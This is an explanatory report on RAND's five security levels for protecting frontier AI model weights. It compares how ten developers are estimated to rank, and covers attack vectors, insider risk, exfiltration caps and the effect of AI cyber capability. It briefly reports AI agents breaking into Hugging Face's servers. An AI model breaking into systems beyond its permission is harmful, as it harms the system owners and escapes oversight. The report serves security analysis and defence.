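# Estimating the security gap between the best- and worst-protected frontier AI developers

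## What a security level is and which developers are compared

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model without its developer. Several of the leading AI companies keep these files secret and sell access to their models over the internet. The files would be harder to steal from some companies than from others, and outsiders have tried to estimate the difference. They usually use a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organisation RAND published in May 2024. The security gap is the difference in level between the best- and worst-protected developers.

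### Why a thief would want the weights

Training a frontier model, one at or near the best available capability, costs far more than running it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent for every thousand tokens (word fragments) that a finished model processes. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, but RAND judged that easier to steal than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from the weights file. The prices date from 2024 and the models are long out of date, but theft remains worthwhile as long as training costs far more than running a model.

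In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explained that a thief who runs a stolen model on his own machines also escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the model's refusals with further training. Rodriguez raised the objection that a stolen model soon falls behind the next generation. Nevo agreed that this matters for economic competition between countries, though even there he thought a theft might give the thief years of advantage. He thought it matters much less for the risk that someone will use the model to do something terrible, because a model that can help with that today can still help after its maker has released a better one.

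RAND's second reason for choosing weights over an AI company's other secrets was that a company has some hope of protecting them. The files run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and few employees need to read them directly. An engineer can memorize an architecture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) introduced a parallel scale for such research secrets. To distinguish the two scales, it renamed the 2024 levels "weight security levels" but kept their definitions unchanged. A company can rate high on one scale and low on the other, and the levels discussed here are always those for weights.

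### Why the protection is hard to see

The better a company protects its weights, the less it should disclose about its methods. RAND's measures for SL4 include treating details of the security system as sensitive and discussing them only in places the company considers secure. At SL3, a company plants decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server nobody has reason to touch, and most employees should not know where they are. Even an honest insider can therefore describe only part of the system. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish some information about their own defences.

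The public record of thefts doesn't show how well a company is protected, because a company with no known theft may have good defences or may have had its weights stolen without noticing. Most intrusions by capable, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

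### The attacks and the attackers

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. It compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, from these interviews and the published literature, and sorted them into nine categories. Some are routine for hackers, such as running code on a machine through an unpatched flaw or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others go through suppliers, physical break-ins, signals that hardware leaks as it runs, or the model itself, which an attacker can query until the answers contain enough information to rebuild it. The last category covers people, whom an attacker can bribe, blackmail or place in a job. RAND kept a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely,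 or if several reported unpublished cases.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector would be for attackers of five strengths, which RAND calls operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. They assumed the victim had the protection of an average technology company. They judged eight of the 38 vectors probably infeasible for the three weaker kinds of attacker and feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Those eight help distinguish a company that can stop criminals from one that can stop a state, because a company that thinks only about criminals has no reason to defend against those vectors.

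Each security level corresponds to the operational capacity with the same number. The table lists the attacker's resources and quotes RAND's description of what a system at that level can do against such an attacker.

| Level | Attacker's budget | Team and time | Infrastructure and access at the start | RAND's claim for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 (OC1) | up to $1,000 | one person with limited expertise, several days | none | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
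| SL2 (OC2) | up to $10,000 | one broadly capable person, several weeks | own hacking infrastructure, no access | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" of moderate effort or without a chosen target |
| SL3 (OC3) | up to $1 million | ten experienced professionals, several months | major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with less money and skill but significant access | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
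| SL4 (OC4) | up to $10 million | 100 people from several professions, a year | vast infrastructure and state powers such as legal cover and intercepted communications | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
| SL5 (OC5) | up to $1 billion | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | state infrastructure and access built up over decades | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the institutions strongest in cyber operations |

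No level in the table guarantees that an attack will fail. In the last column, SL1 through SL4 are described only as "likely" to stop the attacks they cover, and for SL4 this applies only to "most" of the "standard" operations. For SL5, the claim is only that someone could plausibly argue that the attacks would fail.

SL4 and SL5 also differ more in how highly the attacker prioritizes the target than in who the attacker is, since the same intelligence service can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. A developer at SL4 would probably withstand such a service's routine operations but could still lose its weights if the service made them a priority.

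The steps between levels also differ in size. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum. Two developers one level apart may therefore be close together or far apart, depending on where they are on the scale.

The third row, SL3, covers both a criminal gang of ten and a single disgruntled researcher. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes a comparable investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. RAND requires a company at SL3 to be ready for both, so a company that is good at keeping hackers out but does little to guard against its own staff has not reached SL3.

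All this assumes that the attacker is a foreign power working in secret. RAND warns that a developer's weights will be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

### What separates one level from the next

For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, which lists the minimum concrete measures it estimates a system needs. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also has everything from SL1 and SL2. They are looser than the definitions. RAND offers them as information for security teams and says they are not a full standard or a compliance regime. In its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, co-author Dan Lahav's company Irregular calls them "preliminary" systems that "roughly achieve" each level. Placing a real company on the scale is hard for other reasons too, but a few of the measures show what moving up a level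 involves.

At SL2, the whole relevant development team may have access to the weights. Team members log in with hardware security keys, the system records what they do, and the weights stay on servers, not laptops. A researcher may still copy the weights to another server inside the company if the same rules apply to the copy. RAND says the SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

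At SL3 nobody can read the weights file directly. Authorised staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and RAND offers three ways to arrange this. Staff can use a small set of functions checked by the security team, such as one that takes in text and returns only the model's answer. They can run any code on a server that lets out very little data, for example less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Or they can work freely in a room with no network connection and no storage devices going in or out. RAND limits the second arrangement to 100 people and the third to 50, and allows no more than 20 people to make copies. Each full copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive.

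In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo explained why few employees should have full read access to the weights. Suppose a chief executive gives 50 employees this access and is 98 percent sure that each one won't steal the weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98^50). With 20 such employees, it falls to about 33 percent. The 98 percent is only an illustration (Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be so sure of 50 people), and the SL3 rules are meant to ensure that no single employee can steal a copy. Still, the calculation shows why a careful company that trusts its staff can be stuck at SL2.

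RAND notes that many existing ways of working are incompatible with SL3 because they need full access to the weights. These include popular software for debugging models and for studying their internals.

SL4 is stricter than SL3 mainly about data leaving the servers. The weights are kept only in installations physically separate from everything else, and the limit on outgoing data covers every connection instead of only some. Hardware enforces the limit, for example cables with too little bandwidth to carry more. RAND suggests a ceiling of 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, but says the figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model that would be 50 gigabytes a year, so a complete copy would take 20 years. But a thief may not need a complete copy. Compressed versions of a model can work decently, and parts of some models may be useful by themselves, so RAND advises assuming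 that the valuable part is at most a tenth the size of the file. Here that would be at most 100 gigabytes, which could be taken within two years unless the company lowered the ceiling to match.

RAND also asks for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 people at SL4. The number of independent layers of defence, each meant to hold if all the others fail, rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the storage rules for SL4. In 2024 it judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

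The experts agreed less about the higher levels. Their views converged on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. Above SL3, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about the measures that separate one level from the next. Some insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others found this unnecessary or unworkable. The limit on outgoing data led to what RAND calls a "heated debate". Two well-informed people could therefore know exactly what a company does and still put it on different levels.

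### The ten developers

The comparison covers ten developers. Five belong to American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, which some 2026 reports call SpaceXAI. Mistral is French. The other four are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), and Z.ai (GLM).

The developers have different things to protect because some publish their model weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are open-weight developers, which means they let anyone download the weights of their main models. Mistral and Alibaba publish many of their models but reserve others, including some of their strongest, for paying customers. Meta became known for its downloadable Llama models but has since moved towards keeping its best work closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their leading models private, although OpenAI and Google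 also publish smaller models. xAI has released older versions of its Grok model after replacing them. Any of these policies can change with the next release.

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public. For an open-weight developer, a security level is therefore meaningful only for unreleased models, whether they are still in training, awaiting publication, or being kept private. Poor security may do such a company little harm if the stolen model was due for release a few weeks later. It would do much more harm if the company kept its strongest model private.

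These ten developers could be one security level apart or several. If the weakest is at SL2 and the strongest at SL3, a lone professional would probably fail against both, while a ten-person gang with $1 million might succeed against the weakest but would probably fail against the strongest. If they range from SL1 to SL4, one person with $10,000 and a few weeks might succeed against the weakest, while a state team of a hundred would usually fail against the strongest. That is about as wide as the gap could be, unless a developer has since reached SL5, which RAND thought was out of reach in 2024.

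## How to state the question so that it can be answered

A claim that a company is at SL3 can turn out right or wrong only if it specifies which model the thief wants, who the thief is, how long the thief has, and what chance of success still counts as protection. Otherwise, two people can agree on every fact about the company's security and still disagree about whether it is at SL3. They may have in mind different models, different attackers, or different periods, such as the next two months and the next two years. RAND's definitions don't resolve this because they don't give a probability for "likely".

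### Filling in the four blanks

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) specifies the attacker, the target, the time allowed and the probability of stopping the theft. It is part of AI 2027, a scenario of AI development up to the end of 2027, and uses RAND's five attackers. In the forecast, a developer is at a given level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing the weights of a frontier model in under two months. A ten-person criminal gang with $1 million should therefore have at most a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights from a level 3 developer in that time.

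The two-month limit makes the size of the model matter. In Dean's scenario the leading model takes up 10 terabytes in April 2027, so a thief would have to move 5 terabytes a month. By December the file has shrunk to 5 terabytes, because automated research has made models more efficient, and half that speed is enough. The same cap on outgoing data therefore protects the company less well in December than in April. (Dean's figures don't all fit the definition. He gives 1 terabyte a month for a 4-terabyte model in December 2025, and at that speed the copying would take four months.)

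It is also unclear whether the two months cover the attacker's whole operation or only the copying. Dean keeps RAND's descriptions of the attackers, in which an OC4 operation lasts a year and an OC5 operation several years. If the two months cover the whole operation, a company could reach level 4 without being able to withstand a year-long operation by a state team. If they cover only the copying, after unlimited preparation, level 4 is far harder to reach. Dean's attention to transfer speeds suggests that he meant the copying, but he doesn't say so.

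In an online forum discussion of RAND's scale, one participant used a rougher definition, calling security state-proof if even a top-priority Chinese effort would likely (80 to 90 percent) fail to steal the weights within two years. This allows a 10 to 20 percent chance of theft where Dean's standard allows 5 percent, but over a period twelve times as long. If the attacker is the same and the risk is equal in every two-month stretch, the forum definition is stricter. A system that only just meets Dean's standard would have a 0.95^12, or about 54 percent, chance of surviving two years. To have an 80 percent chance, it would need a 98.2 percent chance of surviving each stretch, and to have a 90 percent chance, it would need 99.1 percent. Real risk is not spread this evenly. An intelligence service may spend its first months preparing, in which case surviving the first two months is even weaker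 evidence about the next two years.

The participants in that discussion also had different attackers in mind. One used "top priority" to mean one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, which is roughly RAND's OC5. Another took it to mean one of the three main aims of the Chinese state, on a par with its own survival, and replied that nobody would get 80 percent protection against that. The second participant accepted the correction but still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file for two years while it was in daily use. Agreeing on the attacker therefore settled the part of the disagreement that was about words, but they still disagreed about what defences can do.

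Dean's 95 percent assumes that somebody tries. The chance that a company loses its weights in a given period also depends on how many attackers try, and a badly protected company that nobody has targeted will have a clean record. RAND's experts likewise scored the feasibility of each attack for a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If five gangs each have an independent 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23 percent (1 − 0.95^5). It would be lower if they all relied on the same flaw, because they would tend to fail together.

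### Controls and outcomes

RAND defines its security levels by outcomes (which attackers the system would probably stop), but its benchmarks list controls (what the company has in place). To connect the two, RAND identified the weakest class of attacker that could feasibly use each attack vector and put the countermeasures in the benchmark for the corresponding level. It then adjusted the lists over several rounds with its experts. This mapping rests on expert judgment about a typical company, so a particular company can score differently on controls than on outcomes.

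A company could adopt every SL3 control but forget a copy of the weights on an old test server with an ordinary password. An auditor who checked the list of controls might put the company at SL3, but a lone hacker with $10,000 who found the server could steal the weights. RAND makes the same point about extra copies, and adds that spending more against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, so better software can't compensate for a corruptible employee.

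A developer can also be more secure than its controls suggest. Suppose a small developer keeps its only unreleased model on machines with no outside connection, in a guarded room that four people may enter. It has no programme to reward outsiders who report flaws and has never hired an external firm to test its defences. RAND's benchmark for SL2 includes both, so the developer's controls put it at SL1, though a criminal gang might well fail to steal the model. RAND allows for such cases by offering the benchmarks as a way to see whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect, rather than reaching the same goal by a slightly different route.

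The sceptic in the forum discussion, who had worked in formal security, thought that documents defining security levels tend to treat security as enforcing a policy, and that even perfect enforcement doesn't help if the policy has holes. He had often told clients that only one measure would give them the assurance they wanted, but they would refuse it, adopt a much weaker substitute and call it equivalent. If this is common, a company's own statement that it meets a level deserves less weight than a description of what it has built.

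The question of who could steal a model is about outcomes, but outsiders mostly see controls and have to guess the outcomes from them. Dean's definition is about outcomes, but he reasoned from a control when he placed the leading American developers, assuming that around 1,000 employees at each could work directly with the weights. An estimate of this kind can be wrong about what the controls are and, even if a company publishes everything, about how well they would work.

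### One company, several levels

A company rarely has just one model in one place. RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: the training run, the research environment, use by the company's own staff, the public online service for customers, and installations run by another organisation. Protection can differ between these settings. For example, a model in training may sit on a closed cluster while researchers experiment on copies of last year's model under far fewer restrictions.

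So a single company can have several security levels on the same day. For example, a developer might have published one model, sell access to a stronger one through a partner's cloud, and still be testing a third in-house. The published model has no level, since anyone can download it. The second is only as safe as the less secure of the two companies holding it. If the developer protects its copy at SL4 and the partner at SL2, the model is at SL2, because a thief will go to the partner. The third might be at SL3, but it would drop to the partner's level as soon as the developer sent the partner a copy.

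The chance that every copy of a model survives an attack is at most the chance that the weakest copy does, and it can be lower. If three copies have a 95, 95 and 70 percent chance of surviving an attacker who tries all of them, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three survive is about 63 percent. Under the same assumption, five copies with a 95 percent chance each have only a 77 percent chance of all surviving. A company that serves its model from many data centres therefore has to protect each one better than a company with a single data centre to be equally safe.

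A sensible comparison between developers covers each company's strongest model whose weights are still private, including every copy, wherever it is.

### How far apart two levels are

The attackers' budgets rise tenfold or a hundredfold from one level to the next, but their staff time rises by different factors. RAND gives the length of most operations only as "several" days, weeks or months. Taking "several" as four throughout gives a rough estimate of how much more staff time each attacker has than the one below.

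| Step | Attacker's budget | Attacker's staff time |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 to SL2 | 10 times | about 7 times |
| SL2 to SL3 | 100 times | about 40 times |
| SL3 to SL4 | 10 times | about 30 times |
| SL4 to SL5 | 100 times | about 40 times |

The step from SL3 to SL4 looks small in budget, but in staff time it nearly equals the step from SL2 to SL3. The budget figures also leave out what a state already has. RAND notes that a capable state pays much less for one more operation than the full cost of the capability, because it develops its tools once and reuses them. An outsider might estimate that a way into a popular web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but an agency that already has one pays almost nothing to use it again. A state also has intercepted communications and legal cover, which a gang cannot buy. So the tenfold budget difference, though it follows from RAND's definitions,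 probably understates how much harder SL4 is to reach than SL3.

A company's position within its level matters too. Suppose we rate each company by the largest attack budget it would probably withstand. A company that can stop operations of at most $900,000 is at SL2, and one that can stop operations of up to $1.1 million is at SL3, although the two are almost equally well protected. Companies with limits of $12,000 and $900,000 are both at SL2, although the second can withstand an attack 75 times as expensive. Gaps of two levels are more regular. The budget at which a level starts is always a thousand times the starting budget two levels below, because one of the two steps multiplies the budget by 10 and the other by 100.

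Fractional levels would help, and Dean uses them. He puts his fictional American company at 2.2 in December 2024 and 2.7 a year later, but a second table rounds both down to 2. He doesn't say what a fraction stands for. If level 2 corresponds to $10,000, level 3 to $1 million, and each tenth of a level multiplies the amount by the same factor, 2.2 would then correspond to about $25,000 and 2.7 to about $250,000. Rounding down would hide that tenfold improvement but count the fourfold improvement from 2.7 to 3.0 as a full level.

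### Why a level can fall while the controls stay the same

RAND fixed its attackers' budgets in 2024, but what a given budget buys has changed since. RAND warned that its feasibility scores described conditions at the time and that some attacks might become much easier. A company whose defences stay the same can therefore drop a security level if attackers get better tools.

AI is the main reason to think this is happening. When RAND published its scale, AI was of little use to hackers. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* (2026) quoted the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as saying that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. AISI measures progress by the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5,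 a 2025 model from Anthropic, reached 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase a year. The previous November, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both released after the newer estimate, did considerably better than either trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one.

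AISI also runs whole simulated attacks. One is a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, which a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for attempts like these, which would cost at most $500 at the 2024 price RAND cited, under half a cent per thousand tokens. The newest models may cost much more to run, but even at ten times that price, one attempt would fit within an OC2 attacker's $10,000 budget.

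These networks were easier targets than a careful AI developer because they had no active defences and the model started with a foothold inside. AISI says that its results do not show how the models would do against defended systems. Its time estimates are also weak at the upper end, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and few timed human attempts at them. At least one real company has since been hacked. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. But those agents came from a frontier developer with vast computing power, so the case is weak evidence of what $10,000 buys.

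Attackers with small budgets also need access to a capable model. Developers of closed models can refuse requests and ban users, but anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware and remove its safeguards. In 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez put China's best models, most of them free to download, about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. Those tests cover far more than hacking, so the delay for cyber skills could be longer or shorter. If it is similar, everyone will be able to do within a year what only a few firms' customers can do today.

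Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage of an attack, and that fairly unskilled criminals were making money from AI-written ransomware. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and much of his testimony was meant to calm the discussion. He argued that the new models were following a long-standing trend. In early 2025, researchers had predicted a score of 87 percent on a well-known programming test for early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 percent, and Mythos scored 93 percent. This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that Mythos broke the trend, but the two used different measures, and a test that stops at 100 percent can't show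 a large jump near the top. The dispute matters little for security levels, because attackers' tools improve a good deal in a year even on AISI's slower trend.

Meserole's other argument is stronger. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers do, and leading developers had begun giving trusted security teams early access. A developer that makes good use of this may keep its security level or rise by one. But a company that does nothing new keeps its old defences while facing better-equipped attackers.

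When attacks become cheaper, the gap in levels between two developers can change even if the ratio between the budgets they can withstand does not. Suppose one developer could withstand a $12 million operation in 2024 and another a $3 million one, which puts them at SL4 and SL3. If AI tools then make every attacker's money go three times as far, the developers can withstand $4 million and $1 million, and both are at SL3. If money goes five times as far, they are at SL3 and SL2. In practice the change would probably be uneven. Meserole expected automation to matter most for targets with weak defences, which skilled attackers used to consider not worth the effort, and in that case the weaker developer's security would fall further. The effect would also vary by type of attack, because the AISI tests covered hacking, and better hacking tools help much less with bribing an employee. Any estimated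 level therefore needs a date, and a rating from 2024 isn't directly comparable with one from 2026.

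## The estimates experts have published

Between February 2024 and May 2026, at least six authors published views on how well AI companies protect their weights. Five of the six put the typical leading company at SL2, SL3 or in between. None reported testing a company's defences, and only two assessed companies individually.

RAND's researchers interviewed 14 senior staff at frontier companies, so they probably know more than any of the six, but they appear to have published no rating of a company. They came closest in RAND's 2026 report on research secrets, where they wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels of a different scale. In a 2025 talk, also called *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo imagined a policymaker telling a company that it was at SL3, but only to illustrate how the scale might help the two sides talk.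 In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney thought it impossible to say exactly where each company stood.

### The typical company from 2024 to 2026

The earliest estimate is from Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In a February talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) gave an "informed guess" that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, and thought this might vary "quite a bit" by company. He meant that they were fairly safe from opportunists, not fully safe from a well-resourced criminal group, and not safe from even a moderately funded state operation. His example of an SL3 attacker was Lapsus$, a hacking group made up largely of teenagers, which had stolen Nvidia source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords by tricking people, without needing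 undiscovered software flaws.

Ladish used RAND's ten-page interim report because the full one was still a few months away. His description of SL3 covers outside groups but doesn't mention insiders, whom RAND's final definition includes. A company that could stop Lapsus$ but not a dishonest engineer would be at SL3 by his description and at SL2 by RAND's final definition.

*AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024) notes that Ladish helped build Anthropic's information security team. When he left in 2022, the team had only two part-time members. By the time of his talk, it had a few dozen people and planned to double soon, though Ladish stressed that he was describing Anthropic from outside.

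Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was much harsher in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that labs were "barely able to defend against scriptkiddies", amateurs who run attack tools written by others. RAND's SL1 stops amateurs, so his description implies SL1 at best, one or two levels below Ladish's guess.

Most of his evidence, however, is about research secrets. He described thousands of people with access to important ideas, almost no background checks, and confidential material on online services that were easy to hack. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night, for which Andreessen gave no evidence. He had less evidence about weights, mainly Google DeepMind's admission that it was at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. He thought the theft of GPT-4's weights would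 not matter much, but worried that companies would not be ready when the weights became more valuable. Ladish's range is the better guide to the security of weights in 2024.

Published estimates had risen slightly by spring 2025. In *Security*, a conference talk on 30 May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3". She said a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and some seemed to be "at a much lower security point". She did not name the companies in any of these groups. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. She said the levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". Her informal figures about the companies' staff came from her own dealings with them, and her estimate of the companies' security levels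 probably did too.

In her talk, Thiergart mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, although she expected this to become rarer. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, weights stay on servers, so a lab where this still happened had not fully met SL2. This is rough evidence for the lower end of her estimate over the upper end.

The most recent estimate appears to be from May 2026, when Theo Bearman called the security of frontier AI companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3 in *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The article appeared in the newsletter The Attack Surface, which a team working on frontier security writes for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In *Introducing The Attack Surface*, the institute calls itself a nonpartisan think tank. Bearman gave no reasons for choosing SL3. He also wrote that a run of recent mistakes at Anthropic showed a "low baseline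 security posture", which is hard to reconcile with SL3 unless he meant SL3 as an upper limit. He may have, since his argument works equally well whether companies are now at SL2 or SL3. He argued that they cannot stop states and should protect their riskiest internal models at about SL4.

These estimates, in date order, seem to show companies moving up by perhaps half a level in two years, and some of that rise is probably real. Anthropic's team has grown, and Bearman found two measures in the company's February 2026 risk report that go some way towards SL4. One lets machines run only approved programs, and the other limits outgoing data, though Anthropic enforced that limit through its network and RAND's SL4 requires hardware enforcement. But Ladish, Thiergart and Bearman did not use a common test, and none of them rated the same company at two dates. If the level did rise, defences must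 have improved by more than half a level, because AI has given attackers better tools in the meantime.

### Insiders and the line between SL2 and SL3

Much of the disagreement over whether companies are at SL2 or SL3 depends on how seriously an author takes theft by a company's own staff. Dean's April 2025 forecast put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 as of December 2024 because he thought their protection against insiders was too weak for SL3. His main reason was that he assumed about 1,000 employees used the weights in their daily research. He also thought the companies probably relied on techniques such as Nvidia's confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it. He wrote that a more established company like Google "might be at" SL3.

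The number of employees alone doesn't determine a company's security level. RAND's SL3 caps on staff numbers don't cover people who only send text to a model through vetted software, so a thousand researchers working that way could be compatible with SL3. Dean's case for SL2 therefore also depends on many of the 1,000 having fuller access. He assumed they did, writing that American companies would gain more from broad access than from restricting it until 2026, but he offered no evidence about any particular company.

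The blog AI Lab Watch, which scores AI companies on safety, criticised Anthropic's security standard in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from about August 2025. Anthropic had claimed to be protected against organised criminals, but its standard excluded insiders who have, or can ask for, access to the systems that process the model weights. The post calls this exclusion "dubious" because it probably covers many employees, and because outsiders can often hack insiders, which makes a company that is vulnerable to many insiders vulnerable to many outsiders too.

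The second reason is strong but has limits. A hacker who takes over an engineer's laptop can do what the engineer is allowed to do, but hardware keys and monitoring make this harder than bribing the engineer. A willing insider also knows which actions will raise an alarm. A company could therefore be better at stopping hijacked accounts than at stopping corrupt employees, though it would still fall short of RAND's SL3.

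The author guessed that OpenAI was "slightly above SL2", found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 entirely credible, and thought it "very implausible" that xAI could stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state. These judgements rest heavily on what the companies had published. In another post, AI Lab Watch rated OpenAI's written standard for its riskier models "SL2 or slightly better", almost the same as the guess about its actual security, though OpenAI could be doing more or less than the document requires. The author acknowledged in that post that company security is opaque and that a company cannot simply demonstrate its level even if it wants to.

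| Author and date | Companies covered | Estimate | Basis | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, February 2024 | most labs | between SL2 and SL3, varying by company | work at Anthropic until 2022, talks with RAND's authors | wanted companies to aim for SL5; sympathy for former colleagues |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | leading American labs | barely safe from amateurs, so about SL1 | own impressions, mostly of research secrets | wanted a government security effort |
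| Dean, April 2025, for December 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | SL2, SL2, perhaps SL3 | assumed staff access, age of the company | his scenario has China stealing American weights |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | frontier labs with closed weights | most finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, perhaps a few starting SL4, some much lower | probably her own dealings with companies | leads work towards SL5 and needs the companies' cooperation |
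| AI Lab Watch, about August 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI | slightly above SL2, SL2, doubtful SL3, below SL3 | companies' published claims | campaigns for stronger safeguards |
| Bearman, May 2026 | frontier companies | broadly SL3 | none given for the level | wanted protection near SL4 for internal models |

The SL1 for Aschenbrenner and the levels for Anthropic and xAI in the AI Lab Watch row are translations into RAND's scale, since neither author used those numbers. SL3 is the closest match to what the two companies claimed.

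### How independent the estimates are

The six authors did not work independently, so their similar answers are weaker evidence than they would otherwise be. Most used RAND's scale, and Ladish said that his conversations with Nevo and Lahav had influenced him a lot. Aschenbrenner recommended RAND's report as the best public guide to what state-proof security requires. Thiergart assumed that most of her audience had read *AI 2027*, the scenario that includes Dean's forecast. Ladish had worked at Anthropic and Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, two of the companies in question. Dean's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, *AI 2027*). These jobs gave them knowledge that outsiders lack, but only about those two companies.

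*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the author's personal view that AI companies were a long way from stopping state attackers. It cites Aschenbrenner as having already made the claim and takes its standard from RAND, so treating it as a seventh independent estimate would count one opinion twice. The post does add useful detail about why SL5 is hard to reach, such as how much research software comes from developers working alone.

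If n estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. No one has measured the correlation for these six estimates, but if it were 0.6, their average would be only as accurate as that of 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5 independent estimates. If each estimate were typically wrong by one security level, such as the distance from SL2 to SL3, the average would typically be wrong by about 0.4 of a level for six independent estimates and about 0.8 for these six, before allowing for their different dates.

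Unlike the others, Dean had anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. The published questions covered whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, whether companies would need government help to reach SL5 and how hard that would be, and how likely it was that a team of closely watched employees included a spy. None covered which level a company was at, so the ratings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the forecasters' own.

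The polls are weaker evidence about security levels than they look. Respondents largely agreed that a state would steal a model before 2030, and Dean took this as a sign that current security was far from stopping states. But his standard for a state-proof company is 95 percent protection over two months, and there are about 28 two-month periods between April 2025 and the end of 2029. If a state made an independent attempt in each, a company that just met the standard would have about a 76 percent chance of losing its weights at least once (1 − 0.95^28). The respondents could therefore have expected a theft even from a company that met Dean's standard.

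Every author in the table also wanted companies to take security more seriously, which could make their estimates too low. Some also had reasons to be generous. Thiergart's task force depends on the companies' goodwill, and Ladish made a point of praising the people working on the problem. The two pressures may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much.

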